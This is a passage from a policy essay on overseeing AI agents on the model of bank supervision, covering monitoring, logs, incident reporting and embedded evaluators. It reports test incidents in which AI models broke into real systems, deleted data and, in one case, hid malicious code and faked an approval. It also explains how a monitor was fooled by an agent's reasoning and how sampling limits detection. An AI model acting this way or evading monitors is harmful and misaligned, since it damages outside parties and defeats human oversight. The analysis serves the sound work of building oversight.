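| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database | About 1% | 66% |
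| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | About 50% | 55% |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Some, once it wrote about the harm | 7% |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it could not end its task | – | – |

Anthropic found these incidents by going through past records, not through an alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents. Anthropic missed a batch of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January. Staff came across that batch in August while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched all 481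 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Before July, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact.

In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents, and no aim beyond the assigned task. This is reassuring, but the search relied on the agents' own records, so it was more likely to find agents that had left those records intact. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

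The finding does not extend to a separate incident in July at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models internet access. In ten of the 122 runs of one test, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. One agent hid malicious code inside a genuine software fix and used a second account to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. Deceiving outsiders is different from an agent deleting its own logs, but it is still deception.

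### The monitor that believed the agent

The later review missed Mythos 5's attack because the monitor, itself a Claude model, accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor took this to mean that the attack was permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. Société Générale's control staff made the same mistake with Kerviel, as did Claude Fable when judging traders' orders.

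Always hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem, since the review would have caught the internal research model only because that model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would cover both cases at roughly double the cost.

A monitor's weakness matters even more when it checks few of the actions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic checked only 0.2% of the traffic containing the incidents that led it to raise its risk rating. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions and the company checks a random 0.2% of all actions. A monitor that recognises half of the harmful actions it checks has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one, while a monitor that recognises 1% has about a 2% chance.

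Anthropic's investigators also relied too much on the model's explanations at first. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September they had rerun the models from points in the middle of each incident, with small changes to the evidence. Mythos 5 changed its behavior little when the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. Investigators of AI agents can test an explanation by replaying a decision with one fact changed, which a bank cannot do with a trader.

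Anthropic says its new monitors, which block attempts to escape from a test, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But the company built them after the incidents, so this is a test on familiar cases, and Project Hertha's models did much worse on schemes they had not seen. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. An earlier AISI report, announced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, had described ways oversight could weaken.

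### What nobody has counted

Nobody has measured the base rate of misconduct by deployed agents. The four incidents found in 481 million transcripts don't establish one, because the search looked only for signs of internet access and its result covers only cases as serious as those four. Many of the transcripts also came from training and testing rather than customers' work, and one run can produce several transcripts. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, a much higher rate of about one in 23,500, but those runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards.

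The rates were much higher in simulations. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But the software running these simulations was meant to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

The share of misconduct that monitors miss is just as uncertain. Anthropic's August search found the four incidents the company already knew about, but this is a very small test for missed cases. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time. The test also included only incidents that earlier searches of the same kind had found.

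AISI is more careful with its monitor for models cheating in its evaluations. It tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and it presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds. In one case, a model trying to cheat ran code on an outside service to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert.

Anthropic thinks conduct like that in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the safeguards are on. That is plausible, but checking it would require reading a random sample of customers' sessions, which many customers would not want. Reviewers would also need a definition of misconduct that covers lesser faults, such as weakening a software test.

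## Proposals to supervise AI agents as banks are supervised

Outsiders learn most of what they know about deployed agents from what AI companies choose to publish. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can read a bank's records, question its staff and order changes. Several proposals would give outsiders similar access to AI companies, and in late 2026 two developers let independent evaluators into their offices.

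### The case for copying bank supervision

Wills makes the fullest argument in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Wills defines supervision as two powers combined. Officials can gather information without opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at any level. They can then choose a response, from informal advice to delaying a product or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence.

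Under this plan, the law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. At first, officials would mostly spread good safety practices between companies, and would use their stronger powers only if they found serious risks. This way, the government could learn about a fast-changing technology before writing detailed rules. It would also learn about unannounced systems that companies use internally.

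The evidence from banking partly supports Wills. Italian inspections increased reporting mainly when they led to disciplinary action, which suggests that supervisors need the power to discipline as well as access. But U.S. Bank and TD Bank underfunded their monitoring for years while under this kind of supervision. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer to an industry that pays much better than the government, use their discretion arbitrarily, or attract hackers by holding companies' secrets. Wills judges these risks to be manageable but does not measure them.

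Scale is another difficulty, because a threshold based on computing power would cover a few developers but not the thousands of companies that use agents.

A bolder claim comes from ssavitt, in *The Blueprint Already Exists*, which calls the match between automated trading and AI agents "exact". The post, which also makes a commercial pitch for such products, pairs four financial controls with equivalents for agents:

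- Brokers' records of why they sent an order to a particular exchange become records of why an agent acted.
- Rules on storing brokers' records become rules on storing agents' logs.
- The clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller, becomes a gate that blocks any important action without a valid authorisation.
- Trade surveillance becomes a search for agents whose behaviour departs from their normal pattern.

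The market access rule is a better model for the gate than the clearing house, because it makes brokers block bad orders before they reach an exchange, while a clearing house generally steps in after two parties have agreed a trade. Limits of that kind, along with the kill switches that EU trading firms must already have, are the strongest part of the case because they work regardless of what an agent intends.

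### The case against

Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025), argue that supervision designed for people is too slow for AI. Supervisors use penalties to influence a bank, which must then control its AI, but fines, lost bonuses and a damaged reputation do not deter the algorithm itself. Banks often cannot explain an algorithm's decisions, and its internal states are not preserved, so investigators have only a sparse audit trail.

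Quarterly inspections are too slow to catch individual actions by AI agents, so the objection about speed is correct on that point. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute, they will take about 130 million between inspections. But bank inspectors do not try to catch individual payments either. They check the bank's monitoring, which has to keep up with the payments.

The point about penalties is weaker. A fine cannot deter a cash deposit machine, but it mattered to the people at Commonwealth Bank who decided how to monitor the machines. Penalizing a company fails only if the company cannot control its agents even when it wants to. A company can also keep an audit trail of an agent's instructions, actions and results in far more detail than it can record an employee's work, though the trail may not show why the agent acted as it did.

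Under US guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, a bank rated a model's risk, validated the model before using it, and reviewed it from time to time. Kurshan and colleagues object that this approach assumes a stable model and stable data, while agents adapt and affect one another. They propose four layers of control: software beside each model that can intervene within milliseconds, oversight by the firm, monitoring agents run by the regulator, and independent auditors. The layers would use varied designs so that one successful attack could not disable them all.

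A supervisor could solve part of this problem more simply by requiring new tests whenever a company changes an agent's model, tools or permissions, since the company can freeze the version of the model it uses. That would not help with agents that change one another's behaviour.

Checking agents one at a time can also miss harm that appears only in their combined outcomes. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, with a true score of 700, but one has long credit histories and the other has short ones. The agents subtract 10 points for uncertainty from applicants with long histories and 40 from those with short ones, then approve anyone above 680. The first group scores 690 and gets loans, while the second scores 660 and does not.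 Every agent passes a check that it treats equal scores equally, but the bank has turned away an entire group. A single agent could produce the same result, so the example shows the need to check outcomes more than it shows a danger specific to using many agents.

The three researchers, who work at the bank Santander, propose a score for how closely a fleet's behaviour matches what the bank expects. It is 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not overlap at all. The score can stay high despite large changes in behaviour. If a fleet that should refuse 10% of applicants refuses 40%, the score falls only to about 0.91. A few thefts among millions of payments would barely change it. The researchers tested the design only in simulations, and they say it depends on every important action passing through a checkpoint.

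New guidance, SR 26-2, has replaced SR 11-7 but keeps the principle that banks must manage the combined risk of models that interact.

### Identity checks

Banks have to know their customers, and some people now propose "Know Your Agent" rules. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that such rules would need to establish who authorised an action, what limits that person set, whom the agent dealt with, and whether the other side delivered. For example, a company might let a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 with approved suppliers until Friday. A supplier could check this mandate before accepting an order, and an investigator could check it afterwards.

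Delegation makes this harder. The purchasing agent might hire a second agent to compare prices, and the second might pay a third for data. Gong argues that every economically important step has to stay within the original mandate, so identifying the first agent is not enough.

In ordinary finance, software cannot become a customer on its own, because somebody has to open an account and accept liability. Blockchain-based finance already lets software control a wallet and trade without that step. Gong therefore expects blockchain-based finance to be the first testing ground for agents that deal with one another, but does not claim that it is safer.

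A registry of agents would be only as reliable as its checks on their owners. A company can create another agent in seconds, so a spending limit should apply to all its agents combined. But checking owners would mean that many honest people had to show a passport to use an AI research assistant.

### Mandatory logs

US brokers must store records in a form that nobody can overwrite or, since a 2022 amendment, in a system that tracks every change. ssavitt would apply similar rules to agents. Each record would include the time, the agent's instructions, its action, and a hash of the data it saw. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, so it changes if anyone alters the data. It is useful only if somebody outside the company also has a copy of the hash, because otherwise the company could alter the data and calculate a new one.

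The post also proposes that investigators be able to replay a decision and get the same result. That works for a conventional trading program, but a language model can give different answers to the same input, and the website it consulted may have changed. An investigator would often have to rerun the decision many times and report how frequently the agent made the same choice, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins.

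Logs also need to show the outcomes of an agent's actions, not just whether each action was allowed. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, recommends controlling intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds could make 10,000 permitted refunds to the wrong people.

### Incident reports

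Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is used for, whether or not it is an agent. Software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers is "high-risk", while an agent that writes code usually is not. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The deployer must also monitor it, tell the provider about serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. The July amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of the most powerful general models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

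California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Examples include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not qualify on the facts it published, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

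New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the most literal borrowing from bank supervision so far, it also places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

These laws mostly concern what AI systems do. A Canadian case raised the question of when a company should report what a user says. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police because it saw no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone. After Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, OpenAI said it had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account to the police. It also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account after the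 ban.

This is an early form of reporting threshold. OpenAI's old standard was far stricter than the "reason to suspect" that obliges a US bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Lowering it would catch more attackers but also refer many more harmless people to the police. Suppose a strict standard leads a company to refer 200 people a year, of whom three would have attacked somebody, and a looser one leads it to refer 20,000, of whom eight would have. The police would have to check 2,500 people for each attacker instead of about 67. A mistaken referral can also do more harm than an unnecessary SAR, which may never be read, because it can send officers to the home of a novelist or a depressed teenager.

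The public blames a company that made no referral before a killing, but rarely hears about needless referrals. In Takáts's model, this imbalance produces defensive reporting. A legal threshold for referrals should therefore protect a company that made a reasonable decision on the evidence it had, just as US inspectors are supposed to protect banks that do the same.

### Named managers

Since 2016, senior managers at UK banks have needed individual approval from the regulators and a written statement of their responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

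An AI company could name an executive who is accountable for monitoring its agents. That would weaken the incentive to cut the monitoring budget and leave shareholders to pay the penalty later. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that responsibility will be easy to assign, because a failure could lie with the deployer, the vendor, an executive or the model's developers. Naming an executive settles who has to answer questions, but not who caused the failure. The "reasonable steps" standard helps because the executive is judged on their own effort, not on everything the agent does. The standard would be unfair to an executive who lacked the budget or authority to do the job.

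### Examiners inside the company

Government examiners work on site at some of the largest banks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this precedent when he promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun the work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace.

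The terms Anthropic gave METR look generous. Anthropic compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, and encouraged its staff to talk to METR's researchers as colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These details come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement.

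METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence.

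Even so, the access was useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's statement was defensible but misleading, and outsiders could not have known that without seeing the private version.

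OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
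- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That makes it closer to a contractor than an examiner.

METR's task is especially valuable because it may produce an outside check on missed cases.

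Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

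That last restriction could matter a great deal. At U.S. Bank, employees knew about the alert caps long before the authorities did, and the minutes left out the real reason for ending the tests. An evaluator who heard something similar at OpenAI might be unable to report it. Apollo could at least say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo has already complained about those limits and that they could stop it from reaching a definite conclusion.

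| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Company's consent | Company's consent |
| What they can see | The bank's records and staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Material within an agreed scope |
| Who reads the findings | The bank and its regulator | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions |
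| Power behind the findings | Regulator can order changes | Publicity | Publicity |

Bank examiners publish almost nothing about individual banks, and they do not need to, because the regulator can order a bank to change. Evaluators at AI companies have little power except to publicize what they find, so redacting their findings weakens them far more than it would weaken bank examiners.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These are serious weaknesses, although the essay predates METR's November report, which showed that inside access can correct a company's public account. Government examiners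 can also grow too close to a bank, but the bank cannot end their access.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic doubt. She considers talk of "auditing" premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is right about the largest risks, but an examiner does not need such methods to establish the kinds of facts that mattered at U.S. Bank: what share of agents' actions a monitor covers, how many alerts people read, and whether somebody capped the number.

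### What financial regulators expect, and the AI they use

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that outcomes from multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and where people should oversee them. FINRA's annual reports do not create new rules, although ssavitt calls these suggestions obligations. Dubai's paper likewise states that it is not guidance or policy. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that banking regulators in the United States and Europe were also scrutinising agents by October.

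Two government efforts apply to agents beyond finance, but neither creates a supervisor. In a voluntary framework published in January 2026, Singapore's media and technology authority advised organisations to limit what agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. In February, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative to develop standards for agents, including for their identity.

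The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets firms try out AI in real markets while its staff comment on how the firms test and monitor it. The FCA does not test or approve the systems itself. According to *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the programme has found so far that an agent can carry out a task in so many ways that nobody can test all the relevant ones before release, and that human control is only a limited check on the rest.

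The FCA is also preparing to use its own agents. It regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and will take on the anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Its chief executive said in June that the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" in market monitoring, which draws on a billion rows of data a day. At that volume, a tool that wrongly flagged one row in a million would produce 1,000 false alerts a day.

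Danielsson and Uthemann would go further and connect supervisors' AI directly to the banks' AI, so that supervisors could test how the banks' AI would respond to a shock. This would be much faster than waiting for a quarterly report. However, a bank's AI could learn to recognise the supervisor's questions, and if both sides used the same vendor's model, they might miss the same problems. Supervisors would still need to check some answers against what the bank's systems did.

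### Six tests for the comparison

A finding about banks or exchanges may depend on conditions that AI agents do not share. Six questions help to identify those conditions:

- Can the monitor tie each act to an identity? Limits on total activity, bans and repeat-offender rules all depend on this. A company can usually do it for its own fleet, while a developer may not know which of its accounts belong to the same customer.
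- Can the monitor see the whole activity? A bank sees one part of a payment chain. A developer may see one part of a project that uses several companies' models.
- Can anyone learn the truth later? A merger announcement reveals which earlier trades were suspicious, but nothing similar exposes most money laundering. A deleted database will come to light, while a copied file may not.
- Does the monitor gain from not finding anything? A bank may lose a customer. A developer may have to delay a product, so findings about firms that report other people's misconduct may not hold for firms that report their own.
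- How fast do the watched parties adapt? Customers at one Danish bank did not visibly react to a change in a secret threshold. Agents can make thousands of attempts in a day, and training against a monitor can teach them to avoid it.
- Can the monitor test the watched parties before release? A bank cannot rehearse a crime with copies of its customers, but a developer can stage one with a thousand copies of an agent, as long as they do not recognise the test.
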